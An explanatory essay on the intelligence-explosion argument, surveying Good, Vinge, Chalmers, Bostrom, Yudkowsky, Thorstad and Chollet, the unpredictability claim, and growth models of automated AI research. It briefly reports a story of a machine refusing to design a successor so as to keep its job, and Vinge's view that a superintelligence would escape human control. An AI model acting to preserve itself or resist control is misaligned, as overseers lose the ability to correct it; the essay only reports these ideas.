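# The intelligence-explosion argument and the claim that its results cannot be predicted

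## What do the intelligence-explosion argument and the unpredictability claim say?

The intelligence-explosion argument starts from the premise that building artificial intelligence (AI) is intellectual work. If a machine could do that work better than people can, it could build a better machine, that machine could build a better one still, and human intelligence would soon lag far behind. The British mathematician Irving John Good gave the argument its standard form in 1965. The unpredictability claim, which often appears with it, is that no one can forecast what human intelligence would achieve once AI magnifies it, or what an AI far more capable than any person would do. Its best-known wording comes from an open letter that thousands of AI researchers and others signed in 2015.

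For decades these ideas appeared mostly in science fiction and a small speculative literature. The leading AI companies now aim to automate their own research, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) urges governments to prepare in case the companies succeed. Its co-authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

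In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine would surpass people at it and could design even better machines. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

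Good's passage describes a single step of the process. The repetition is implicit, as Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*: the first AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better than the last at intellectual work, AI research included. The argument is also conditional. It concerns what would follow if someone built an ultraintelligent machine, and it gives no reason to think that anyone can. (Good separately thought it more likely than not that someone would do so within the twentieth century.)

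Good also concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Some quotations of the passage stop just before this condition, as in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. Good also left it out when he restated the argument at the end of his paper.

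The docility condition has no bearing on whether the explosion happens, because a machine that no one could control could still design better machines. It affects whether people benefit, and Good was less sure of that than the phrase "last invention" suggests. He opened the paper by declaring that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. But when he estimated the machine's value, he noted that "the sign is uncertain". He took an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world and suggested a million times as much for the machine (a "megakeynes"). The machine might give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, or it might make humanity redundant.

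Alan Turing anticipated part of Good's argument. Alongside Good's paper, Chan and colleagues cite Turing's *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk he gave on a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester. In *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, Wilks (2019) quotes another of Turing's remarks from 1951. Turing warned that a machine that can think "might think more intelligently than we do", and that even if people kept such machines subservient by cutting the power "at strategic moments", they should feel "greatly humbled". The remark covers both machines surpassing people and the problem of controlling them, but not the loop in which machines design better machines.

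### Human-level AI, superintelligence and the loop

Human-level AI is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can do. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best human performance on essentially all intellectual tasks. Good's term "ultraintelligence" meant something close to this.

Authors define these thresholds differently. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, counts a system as artificial general intelligence (AGI) if it at least matches the median person's performance on a very broad set of cognitive tasks. It requires a superintelligence to outperform groups of thousands of experts working together for years, whereas Good compared his machine with one person at a time. The difference matters because large teams build modern AI, and a machine that could outperform any single engineer might still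 fall short of a company of engineers.

Good thought the step from human-level AI to ultraintelligence would be small. B. V. Bowden said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a human, since it is easier to produce human brains by having children. Good replied that anyone who could build such a machine could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost.

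Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do the same. Ord uses the term for everything from cases where people do almost all of the work to cases where AI does all of it. He also includes loops whose gains quickly fizzle out, so recursive self-improvement in his sense can occur without an intelligence explosion. Despite the name, a system that builds a successor counts even if it does not rewrite itself. Good had considered both forms. He described a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job, and replied that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

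In Chan and colleagues' current definition, an intelligence explosion is a dramatic, AI-driven speed-up of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. This definition is based on pace and sets no level of ability that AI must reach, whereas Good's version begins with a machine that already surpasses every human.

The loop can run through hardware or software. AI can help design better chips, which add to the available compute, meaning the computing hardware and processing that developers use to train AI, run it and test ideas about it. AI can also help find better algorithms, data and code, which get more out of existing compute. The software loop is faster because developers can put an improved system to work on research almost immediately, while better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction. Chan and colleagues examine a software-driven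 intelligence explosion, which would come from software advances alone, with the stock of hardware roughly fixed.

It also matters whether AI replaces human researchers or augments them by giving them tools that raise what they can do. As long as people choose the problems, read the results and decide what to try next, their number and the speed at which they think still limit progress. Once AI does all of that work, this limit no longer applies, and more compute or more efficient AI has the same effect as adding researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI matched top experts in AI research at running costs like today's, the compute of one leading developer could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of them, whereas such companies now employ thousands. In practice the two routes overlap, since AI can take over some tasks while it assists with others. Good expected the best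 intellectual work to come from people and machines in a close, "symbiotic" relationship, but only until someone built the ultraintelligent machine.

### The sentence in the open letter

The best-known form of the unpredictability claim comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), an open letter calling for research on how to make AI reliable and useful to society. The letter's web page is dated October 2015, but the institute had released it by 11 January, when Galef (2015) announced it in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*.

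The signatories credit human intelligence with everything that civilisation offers, and write that "we cannot predict what we might achieve" once AI tools magnify that intelligence. They say the end of disease and poverty is "not unfathomable".

The subject of the sentence is "we", meaning people who use AI, so the claim is about augmentation and not about what a superintelligence might do on its own. The sentence is part of a passage about benefits, and the word "pitfalls" appears only in the next sentence. Nothing in the letter depends on an intelligence explosion, and the claim could hold just as well if AI improved slowly. The claim is also fairly mild, since the signatories call the achievements unpredictable but immediately name two that they consider possible. The natural reading is that no one knows the upper limit of what people could do with AI, which is a much weaker claim than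 that no one can forecast anything about it.

The physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell had already used an almost identical sentence in *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, which the British newspaper *The Independent* published on 1 May 2014, while the film *Transcendence* was in cinemas. They wrote that the eradication of "war, disease, and poverty would be high on anyone's list". The 2015 letter left out war and cautiously described what is possible instead of listing wishes.

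The article covers more than the letter. Two paragraphs after the sentence on magnified intelligence, it calls an "explosive transition" possible and credits Good with the idea that superhuman machines could repeatedly improve their own design. It also warns that success in creating AI might be the last big event in human history "unless we learn how to avoid the risks". It argues that AI's short-term impact depends on who controls it, and its long-term impact on whether anyone can control it.

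### Vinge and the word "singularity"

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge had combined the intelligence explosion with the claim of unpredictability two decades earlier. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) argued that progress would become much faster once greater-than-human intelligence was driving it. This progress would probably include the creation of still more intelligent entities, each in less time than the one before, as in Good's loop. Vinge named the event "the Singularity" and described it as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The term thus covered both a runaway process and a limit on forecasting. He thought science-fiction writers had been the first to reach that limit, when they tried to extrapolate technology and met "an opaque wall across the future".

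Vinge thought the runaway could begin without machines that replace researchers. He listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that are "awake", large networks together with their users, interfaces so intimate that their users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human intellect. He called the routes that work through computer networks and interfaces Intelligence Amplification, and thought they were very likely an easier road than AI alone. This is an extreme form of augmentation, and it puts his essay closer to the 2015 letter than the essay's title suggests. Vinge also signed the letter, and his name is on the list that *AI Magazine* printed with *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. But he did not expect an ultraintelligent machine to meet Good's condition of docility, and wrote that it would be no more humanity's tool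 than humans are the tools of rabbits.

"Singularity" has several other meanings. In mathematics, a growing quantity has a singularity if it passes every finite level before some fixed date, which is also called singular growth. This is a property of a model, and Ord is not sure that anyone working in the field expects a real quantity to behave that way. Genewein and colleagues note that the word is also used more loosely for the outcome of any rapid AI take-off, whether or not its growth curve has a mathematical singularity. An older use comes from the mathematician John von Neumann. According to a colleague's paraphrase, he spoke of accelerating technology approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary technical progress, without superhuman minds.

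Something can be a singularity in one of these senses but not another. Vinge wrote of an "exponential runaway", but exponential growth, however steep, never reaches infinity at a finite date, so it has no singularity in the mathematical sense. The closest connection between the senses comes from physics. Ord explains that physicists often take a singularity in a model as a sign that the model must break down there and something new must take over.

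### Three claims that people run together

People who discuss superintelligence often treat three claims as one: that AI capability will grow explosively, that no one can forecast the results, and that the results will be bad. Each can be true while the other two are false.

Suppose that an AI system designs computer chips. If chip speeds double every month until they reach a physical limit that engineers had calculated in advance, and the only effect is cheaper computers for everyone, then the growth is explosive but its results are foreseen and welcome. If the chips improve at their old pace and harm no one, but people find uses for them that nobody had guessed, only the unpredictability claim holds. If the chips improve at their old pace and make surveillance cheaper, as everyone expected, the results are bad but foreseen, and the growth is not explosive.

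The writers above combined the claims in different ways. In a lecture titled *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) was certain of the explosion but undecided about its value, saying it might lead to "a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race". By 1965 he had added a claim of some unpredictability. Ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, he wrote, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" The 2015 letter combines unpredictability with hope and omits explosive growth. Vinge held that the explosion was coming and that no one could predict what would follow, and he considered human extinction possible.

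An intelligence explosion would make its own results harder to predict because, as Genewein and colleagues observe, a forecast's margins of error widen rapidly under exponential or faster growth. It would also leave society less time to steer away from harm, which is one of the main worries of Chan and colleagues. But the fact that no one can foresee what people will do with AI tools is not evidence that AI progress is about to explode, and neither is the harm that AI may do.

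## Does an intelligence explosion follow from machines that can design better machines?

An intelligence explosion follows only if we also assume that each improvement makes the next one at least as easy, a premise Good left unstated. Philosophers and AI researchers have since tried to state that premise exactly, and most of their dispute is about whether it is true.

### The missing step in Good's argument

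Set out in steps, Good's reasoning is short:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is better than any person at designing machines.
2. So it can design a better machine than any person can.
3. Each better machine can design a better one in turn.
4. So there is an intelligence explosion.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) explains why the improvement can repeat. An ultraintelligent machine can design a better machine than people can. If people designed the ultraintelligent machine, it can therefore design a machine better than itself. If a more intelligent machine is always a better designer, its successor can do the same, and so on without end.

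Machines could keep designing better machines forever without their intelligence ever passing a fixed limit. Suppose the first machine is 10 percent more intelligent than its designers, the second is 5 percent more intelligent than the first, the third is 2.5 percent more intelligent than the second, and the gains keep halving. Every machine surpasses its designer, but none is ever more than about 21 percent more intelligent than the first machine's designers. If each machine is instead 10 percent more intelligent than the last, intelligence grows a hundredfold within 49 generations.

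Good's conclusion therefore follows only if the gains stay large and keep coming quickly. Steady gains of 10 percent would not produce an explosion if each took twice as long as the one before. The remaining problems may get harder, so an explosion depends on whether the machines get better at solving them at least as fast.

In *The Singularity*, a 2012 reply to 26 commentaries on his paper of the same name, Chalmers recalls a teacher in Berkeley who pointed out that Good's reasoning might apply to teaching. If we taught someone to surpass all existing teachers, this "superteacher" could teach even better teachers, since teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, and there would be a "teaching explosion". Chalmers answers that we may be unable to train a superteacher, and that a teacher who is 10 percent better does not necessarily produce pupils who teach 10 percent better. The human brain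 may also set a limit. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, so anyone who believes in an intelligence explosion needs to show that machine design differs from teaching in these respects.

### From AI to AI+ to AI++

Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that anyone who rejects its conclusion has to say which premise fails. He distinguishes three levels. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. AI++ is thus a demanding kind of superintelligence. The argument has three premises, each of which holds only "absent defeaters", that is, if nothing such as a war or a ban intervenes:

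1. People will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.

The argument concludes, with the same proviso, that AI++ will exist before too long. Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. These limits are generous, so he could be right about AI++ even if progress never became fast enough to fit years of advances into months.

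Chalmers has two arguments that there will be AI. The emulation argument is that the brain is a machine, which people will eventually be able to simulate closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The evolutionary argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to do it much faster. In response to the evolutionary argument, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom objected that intelligence might evolve extremely rarely, and that anyone able to ask how often it evolves would still find that it had evolved in their own case. Chalmers was sympathetic to this worry and relied mainly on the emulation argument in his reply.

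The step from AI to AI+ depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, a way of producing intelligence that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Bowden's remark that it is easier to make human brains by having children fails because having children is not an extendible method. Nobody knows how to improve it to produce geniuses. Brain emulation is also hard to extend, because beyond a certain point a more accurate emulation is only a more faithful copy. Machine learning is extendible, because researchers who reach human-level AI with a learning algorithm can improve the algorithm or extend the training. Since developers now build the leading AI systems with machine learning, the premise that AI will come from an extendible method looks safer than it did in 2010.

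The step from AI+ to AI++ is Good's loop. Chalmers supposes that every machine from the first AI+ onward can create a successor that surpasses it by at least some fixed margin, and he concludes by mathematical induction that the sequence will reach AI++. The margin depends on the unstated premise, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence "always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems". He regards this as the most crucial assumption in the argument.

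The thesis only has to hold for one type of AI, over enough generations to reach AI++. So a physical upper limit to intelligence is an objection only if it lies close to the human level, and Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to such a limit.

For Chalmers, a defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Some defeaters are circumstances, such as nuclear war and other disasters, or shortages of energy, money and other resources. Others concern motivation. People may not want to build more intelligent machines, or governments may stop them. The machines may also decide against building successors, as one does in Good's science-fiction story because it fears for its job. Chalmers considers failures of motivation the most likely defeaters. A single AI+ that strongly wanted to create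 greater AI might overcome these if it came first, but if it came later, other AI+ systems could hold it back.

Diminishing returns do not count as a defeater, because they would mean that the machines lacked the capacity in the first place. If "defeater" covered everything that might prevent superintelligence, the argument would be trivial, since its conclusion would be only that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it.

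### Recalcitrance and reinvestment

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom expressed the same issue as a ratio:

Rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the amount of such effort needed to add one more unit of intelligence. The formula separates how much better the designers become from how much harder their task becomes, whereas the proportionality thesis combines the two.

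If a system that is twice as intelligent contributes twice the effort, and recalcitrance (the effort needed for each unit of improvement) stays constant, growth is exponential and may be quite slow. Bostrom gets an explosion by assuming that recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, so that it halves when intelligence doubles. In his example, as reported in David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

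Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had already recast the question in economic terms in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), where he asks what the returns are on cognitive reinvestment. An AI can use its intellectual work to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, which let it do more intellectual work. He illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in 1942. The reaction depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. It dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes until he shut it down.

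The doubling was that slow only because a small share of the neutrons, about 0.6 percent, came out after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. So the speed of growth depends on how long each round takes as well as on the return per round. (Yudkowsky says that he means this as a simple example of a feedback process and not as evidence about AI.)

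He describes three broad positions on the returns to intelligence. In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1, each further gain in performance takes exponentially more computing, and the benefits of reinvestment soon run out. In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1, as it seems to have been for the world economy, and AI gradually raises the growth rate. In an "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1 and the rounds are short.

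Yudkowsky's evidence for high returns comes from human evolution. It did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had taken to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so the later gains in intelligence did not require exponentially more evolution. He also argues from brain size. Natural selection enlarges a brain only while the benefits of more brain tissue outweigh the drawbacks. Over the last few million years, the brain size at which they balanced kept increasing. Yudkowsky infers that extra brain tissue was becoming more useful, presumably because the brain's "software" was improving. People have never been able to use the gains from agriculture, science or computing to give themselves faster neurons or larger brains. An AI could make equivalent improvements to itself, so he expects its growth to be much steeper than that of human civilisation.

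This is good evidence that intelligence does not become rapidly harder to improve on the way up to the human level, but weaker evidence about what happens above it. Hominids were not designing their descendants' brains, so the record cannot show whether better designers keep finding better designs. The record also comes from a lineage that did reach human intelligence, so Shulman and Bostrom's point about rare evolution applies here too. Yudkowsky discusses both difficulties, calls his summary of the evolutionary record "incredibly oversimplified" and presents the size of the returns as an open problem.

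### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

Thorstad is willing to grant that general intelligence is a coherent concept and that AI may come close to the human level. He doubts the hypothesis that the intelligence of self-improving machines will then grow at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Ordinary exponential growth can be far too slow for this. At 2 percent a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years.

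Thorstad also warns against assuming that fast growth will last. A 1960 model predicted that the world's population would reach infinity in 2026. In 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad gives five reasons for doubt. First, an extraordinary claim requires extraordinary evidence. Second, good ideas become harder to find once the easy ones have been found. Third, a single bottleneck can slow a whole process. If programmers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm's work but not the rest, it will never run more than ten times as fast. Fourth, growth runs into physical limits, as chipmakers have found with transistors only about ten atoms across. Fifth, intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than computing power. He cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power had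 brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs.

Thorstad claims that these reasons put the burden of proof on advocates of an explosion, not that they make one impossible. The point about ideas bears most directly on Good's unstated premise, but it concerns the output of a fixed amount of research, and the feedback loop increases the amount of research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an economic model, assumes that each advance takes more research effort than the last and still produces an explosion if the returns to better AI are high enough. Thorstad argues that even a small decline in research productivity becomes very large when compounded over many cycles. That is true, but increases in research labour also compound, and the outcome depends on which compounds faster.

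Bottlenecks give more reason to think that an intelligence explosion would end than that it would not start. A tenfold speed-up, the maximum in Thorstad's example, would fit five years of progress into six months, which is enough to count as an intelligence explosion under Chan and colleagues' definition.

Thorstad is more convincing on the arguments for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers supports the thesis with one comparison, between Turing and an average person. He says the difference in their design ability was relatively small, but it made the difference between a computer and nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that a single case cannot show that returns stay high over many generations, especially a case from the birth of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. It is also unclear whether the difference in design ability was small. And many of Turing's contemporaries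 may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, so the example does not show that design ability rises with intelligence.

Bostrom's case has a similar weakness. He gives five reasons why recalcitrance might be low. Three are ways of improving an AI: refining the first brain emulation, training the system on more of what people have written, and running it on better hardware. Thorstad accepts that these would help but sees no reason to expect them to lead to superintelligence. The other two are a single brilliant insight in software and a point at which AI turns its general reasoning on itself. These seem to him to restate the hope for an intelligence explosion without supporting it.

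The assumption of falling recalcitrance rests on Moore's law, the historical doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. According to economists whom Thorstad cites, the effort behind each doubling rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, whereas Bostrom treats it as roughly constant. Hardware therefore became more recalcitrant during those years, contrary to what Bostrom's model requires.

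In his reply, Chalmers notes that even if intelligence itself soon reached a limit, increases in the speed and number of machines could take the place of further gains in intelligence. A being that could achieve in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved in five years would be far beyond us, even if none of its individual thoughts were. This argument does not depend on the proportionality thesis, but it makes the outcome depend on the supply of computing hardware.

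### Two answers to Thorstad

In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson (2025) distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis from the strong one. They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety, is much better supported, and faces less compelling objections. They also defend the strong version, using evidence on progress in machine learning and a mathematical model of when strong growth would occur. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, another response to the philosophical critics, concedes more to them. It calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but calls it credible that recursive self-improvement could change AI capabilities quickly enough to matter for safety.

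Defenders of the argument can reasonably respond to Thorstad by making a weaker claim, because his arguments are strongest against growth over many orders of magnitude. If a few generations of rapid improvement are enough to cause concern, the proportionality thesis has to hold only for those generations. But this weaker claim is not quite what Good said, and it does not lead to Chalmers's AI++.

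When Kirk-Giannini presented the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader challenged its assumption that twice as many AI researchers would do twice as much research. The reader argued that copies of one system all have the same ideas and training, whereas each new human colleague brings something different. Kirk-Giannini replied with the example of duplicating Ava, a talented researcher at a top lab. Her copies could work on separate problems and develop separate expertise, while a company that kept hiring engineers would have to settle for weaker ones. The reader accepted this for a few copies but thought that a company staffed entirely by Avas would be a "groupthink factory". Neither had data on the question. It matters because an AI developer can add researchers far more easily by copying an existing system than by designing a better one.

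### Chollet on situation and culture

The AI researcher François Chollet rejected the argument at an earlier step. In his essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), he wrote that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture, so engineers cannot increase it by improving the brain alone. He argued that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for long, and that children who grow up outside human society do not develop normal human abilities. He added that people with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world, and that civilisation, rather than any individual, developed computers and AI. He concluded that a superhuman AI could develop something greater than itself "no more than any of us can."

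Yudkowsky answered Chollet's essay almost line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet had appealed to the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replies that nearly all possible problems have no pattern to find, while the real world is full of patterns. He compares two ways of predicting a biased coin. One always gives heads a 73 percent chance, which is ideal for a coin that lands heads 73 percent of the time. The other, Laplace's rule of succession, starts at 50 percent and adjusts with each toss. After M heads and N tails, it gives heads a chance of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). After a couple of hundred tosses, it does almost as well on the 73 percent coin, and it also works on coins with other biases. In this sense some methods are more general than others,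 and a machine could be more general than a person.

The point about people with high IQs is weak because all humans have essentially the same kind of brain, so the differences among them are poor evidence of what other designs could do. Yudkowsky notes that even the smartest chimpanzees do not build rockets, yet humans reached the Moon.

The objection about culture is more serious. Chalmers answered earlier critics by arguing that AI can have a culture too, since developers can surround it with other intelligent systems and give it a body if it needs one. Chollet's comparison with a lone human also fails if one developer's computers can run millions of AI researchers at once, as Chan and colleagues estimate. Yudkowsky's main example is AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that surpassed all human knowledge of the game after three days of playing against itself. It did this without centuries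 of accumulated Go culture, and he sees no strong reason why a machine could not learn scientific reasoning without accumulated culture too.

The rules of Go are fully known, so a computer can play millions of games and score each of them perfectly. AI research is different because finding out whether a new training method works requires trying it, which takes time and hardware. Chollet's emphasis on the environment is strongest here. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines a modern form of the objection, that extra research labour is of limited use without extra compute for experiments. Yudkowsky accepts part of this. He suggests that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster but had only ordinary computers, progress might speed up by a factor of 50. That figure is a guess, but even a much smaller speedup would be dramatic.

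Chollet also argued that civilisation has long been improving itself recursively, yet science has advanced at a roughly linear pace. Yudkowsky points to the exponential growth of the world economy but broadly agrees with Chollet about recent science. He blames the slow progress on human institutions, which he would not expect to hamper a single unified AI. This explanation would need separate evidence, since progress would be just as slow if ideas were running out.

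### If intelligence is not one quantity

The arguments so far treat intelligence as something a system can have more or less of. Some critics deny that intelligence is a single quantity. After hearing Chalmers give a talk on the subject, one writer complained on the website of the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, that Chalmers had refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++.

Chalmers's definitions presuppose a measure of intelligence, but he shows that the argument can do without one. It requires some ability G that amplifies itself, meaning that systems with more of it are proportionately better at creating systems that have it. It also requires another ability H that people care about and which rises when G rises far enough. For example, G might be programming ability and H the ability to solve scientific problems. If people can create a system with more G than they have, both abilities will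 explode, absent defeaters.

The reformulated argument needs separate support for the link between G and H for every ability of interest. Chalmers finds such a link more plausible for doing science than for being happy. An explosion in the ability to do AI research might leave other abilities, such as political judgement, roughly unchanged.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises an objection from the computer scientist Toby Walsh that there is no reason why the human level should be a special threshold. Chalmers's version of the argument does not require it to be, since a system well below the human level overall could start the process if it were good enough at designing its successors.

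Walsh's other objection is that growth which looks exponential on one scale looks linear on another. This is correct, and it applies to both sides of the debate. Thorstad gives chess ratings as an example of merely linear progress, but every 400 points on chess's Elo scale multiply a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. Advocates of an explosion also cannot just choose whichever scale curves upward. Measuring time instead largely avoids the problem, because how long AI takes to get from one level of ability to another does not depend on the numbers attached to the levels. This is an advantage of defining an intelligence explosion by how many years of progress fit into a month.

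### What is left to measure

The argument is valid once the missing premise is added, and that premise is an empirical claim. To test it, researchers would need to know how much each generation of AI contributes to building the next, how quickly that work gets harder, and how much time and compute each round takes. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a research roadmap for recursive self-improvement, calls for studying gains, time and resources together, because a large gain in one generation does not necessarily shorten the next. It also raises the question of whether progress in AI research carries over to other fields, which is Chalmers's link between G and H.

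Measurements over a few generations could show that the loop has started, but not how far it will go. AI progress that speeds up for a while and then levels off looks the same at first as progress that keeps accelerating. To tell them apart early, researchers would need to know how the returns change as AI improves.

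## What does the mathematics of the feedback loop show?

Once AI does all the research, progress speeds up only if research labour grows faster than the amount of labour each new improvement requires. In the simplest mathematical model, if labour keeps growing faster by any margin, however small, progress becomes infinite within a finite time. If each round of improvement takes some minimum time, progress stays finite but can still be extremely fast.

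### A toy model

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) imagine a fixed stock of computers that runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. The papers show how to run AI researchers with less computing power but do not make the researchers better at research. Each time efficiency doubles, the same computers can run twice as many researchers, who write twice as many papers a month.

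Suppose the first doubling takes 2 papers and each later doubling takes three times as many as the one before, so the second takes 6 and the third 18. One researcher needs 2 months for the first doubling, two researchers need 3 months for the second, and four researchers need 4.5 months for the third. The workforce keeps growing but progress slows down, which Eth and Davidson call a fizzle.

Suppose each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last. The first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 papers, which the growing workforce finishes in 2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months. Each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, so even infinitely many doublings would take only 8 months in total.

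Research gets harder in both cases. Progress accelerates in the second because each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the one before, while the workforce doubles each time.

### The standard model

Chan and colleagues use an equation that is common in the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, and dA/dt is the rate at which it improves. E is effective research labour, the combined research work of people and AI, measured in equivalents of human researchers. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. Doubling E multiplies the rate of improvement by 2^λ, so progress is twice as fast if λ is 1 but only about 1.4 times as fast if λ is 0.5, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

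Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, or the proportional improvement per unit of time:

growth rate = E^λ / A^β

The growth rate of software quality is a fraction with research labour in the numerator and the difficulty of finding improvements in the denominator. The parameter β measures how quickly that difficulty rises as the software improves. If β is 1, each doubling of software quality halves the growth rate a given research team can achieve.

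Full automation ties E to A. If better software halves the compute that an AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many researchers, so Chan and colleagues set E = kA, where k is a constant. Substituting this into the equation gives:

dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β)

Here c is another constant equal to k^λ. The growth rate is now c × A^(λ−β), which rises as software improves if λ is greater than β. Chan and colleagues call the ratio λ/β the returns to research effort, r. Progress accelerates when r is above 1, stays exponential when r is 1 and slows down when r is below 1. In the toy model, r is about 0.6 in the fizzle and 1.7 in the explosion.

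The difference λ − β, not the ratio, determines how sharply progress accelerates, because each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). The initial pace depends on c, which is larger for a developer with more chips, so buying chips speeds up progress in this model but cannot turn a fizzle into an explosion.

Ord analyses the same equation in terms of the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, written here as p (Ord uses r). This exponent exceeds 1 exactly when Chan and colleagues' ratio does.

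### Ten times faster in 17 months

Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01. These values are averages of estimates for three areas of AI research in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). Ho and Whitfill consider the data in this field flawed. The first doubling in the example takes 4.5 months, roughly how long software advances now take to halve the compute needed to train an AI system to a given level.

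The difference between λ and β is 0.39, so each doubling raises the growth rate by about 31 percent, and the next doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, software is 512 times as good as at the start and is improving more than ten times as fast. At ten times today's pace, a year's progress takes about five weeks.

If λ is instead 1.0 and β is 1.25, r is 0.8. Each doubling then takes about 19 percent longer than the last, and nine doublings take almost seven and a half years.

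| Doubling | Months if λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 | Months if λ = 1.0, β = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Second | 3.4 | 5.4 |
| Third | 2.6 | 6.4 |
| Fifth | 1.5 | 9.0 |
| Ninth | 0.5 | 18.0 |
| All nine | 17 | 89 |

In the accelerating case, the doubling times never add up to more than about 19 months. Taken literally, the equation implies infinitely good software at that point, with infinitely many doublings in the last two months. Chan and colleagues point out that this cannot happen, because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware runs at a limited speed. The model must therefore fail before month 19, but the equation does not show when. It might hold until progress is ten times as fast, or it might fail much earlier.

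The example also depends on an unusually high λ. Ord takes λ to be at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time get in each other's way. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. If λ is 1 and β stays at 1.01, the acceleration disappears. If β instead falls enough to keep r the same, progress still becomes ten times as fast, but this takes about 23 months.

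### Millions of researchers

Full automation would also bring a sudden increase in research labour. Chan and colleagues reached their estimate of millions of AI researchers by counting tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. OpenAI alone has enough compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models generated an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, or about one working day. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers. They allow for a tenfold error in either direction, so their range is 2 million to 200 million.

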